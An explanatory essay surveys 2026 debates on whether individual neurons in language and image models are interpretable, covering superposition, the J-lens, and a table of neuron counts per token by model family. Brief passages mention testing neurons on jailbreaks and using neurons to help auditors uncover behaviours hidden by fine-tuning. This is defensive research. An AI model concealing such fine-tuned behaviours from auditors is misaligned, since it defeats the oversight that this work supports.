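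Much of the disagreement is about that second choice. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things if we saw it only at the end of training.

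This explanation is plausible when someone has observed how the neuron developed. Without such a record, it is easy to find a link between almost any two things after the fact. A famous polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Cammarata now argues the neuron detects a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron should also respond to that shape on other objects and stop responding when someone edits the shape out of the picture. Testing such predictions can distinguish a real common cause from a convenient description.

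### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Cammarata's essay also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that would support the superposition explanation.

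To find another cause, Cammarata retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

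This is evidence that a shortage of neurons need not produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in an image classifier. The neurons also became much clearer even though nobody imposed sparsity on them. The result fits poorly with the dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained, where a shortage of neurons produced mixtures whose parts had no obvious connection. But the two networks had different tasks. The image classifier could use coarser concepts, while the dense layer had to reproduce every detail of a layer eight times as wide.

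Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition may occur in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The residual stream has far fewer entries than there are neurons writing to it from all the layers, so it needs compression much more. In the MLP neurons, overlapping features would interfere with each other at every step of a computation, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saves. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting weights into components found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If this view is right, MLP neurons could be fairly clear even when directions in the residual stream are polysemantic. The view is based on toy models and indirect evidence, and has not yet been confirmed in large models.

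### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of a neuron concern the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at the fixed vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the middle of the network affects the output and turns that effect into a list of words.

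One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output toward "John" on two questions. One is about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper, and the other is about the fourth Gospel, which is traditionally attributed to John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it is active did not mention John.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This does not mean that only 1 per cent of neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron can be active on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron is, without adding unrelated concepts at the same time. It does mean that activity on unrelated inputs is weaker evidence of a tangled network than many researchers assumed.

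The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages over many positions in text, some noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. A lens can also show only concepts that correspond to words, so it could miss a neuron's second function if no word expresses it.

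### A smaller share but a larger number

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model, so researchers at inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, they found the smallest share of neurons it could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

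In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
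| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The larger models are sparser by the usual definition, but they have more active neurons to explain. That number matters more to a person than the percentage of zeros. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions of the neurons active on a single token would take about four hours in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours in the largest.

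The increase may be somewhat exaggerated. Larger models have a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is a smaller absolute change for them and may require keeping more neurons. The count also covers everything that affects the predicted probabilities of all possible next words, whereas explaining one answer can take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to explain the choice between two forms of a verb. The objection is therefore strong against explaining a whole large model neuron by neuron, but weaker against using neurons to explain selected behaviours.

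The inneratom-ai researchers have not tested whether the neurons are easy to explain. They plan to study Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate by labelling neurons directly.

### Unusual text

A neuron can also look clear because the test included no texts that reveal its other uses. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. That mode would be easy to miss in a collection with few texts about tornadoes.

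testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that this matters because people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw. An explanation should predict behaviour there, and should tell a reader more than the prompt itself does. The post proposes repeating the tests with several kinds of text:

- random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
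- nonsense, and rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other texts that training gave special weight
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

The average loss barely reflects such cases because they are rare in ordinary text. If weak activations mattered only for recognising a new jailbreak, removing them would hardly change the average. The texts that agents wrote to activate neurons go beyond the original collection, but the agents chose them to fit the neuron's description. Finding a neuron's unexpected uses would require texts chosen without relying on that description.

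### From clear neurons to an explained answer

Even if every neuron had a correct label, a person would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could recognise each of them. But a reader couldn't tell from a list of related concepts which ones were decisive or how the model would answer without one of them. In the Gospel question, knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the model came to activate it.

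Clear neurons can be useful even without a full explanation of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through fine-tuning. These results are causal evidence for the chosen neurons' labels. However, an auditor who picks the most promising neurons needs only some of them to be clear, while a full explanation would need nearly all neurons to be clear.

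Other researchers doubt that the recent work changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the computation in the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent conflict less than they seem to, because Hilton's covers the whole computation and Cammarata's covers the main job of single neurons. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.
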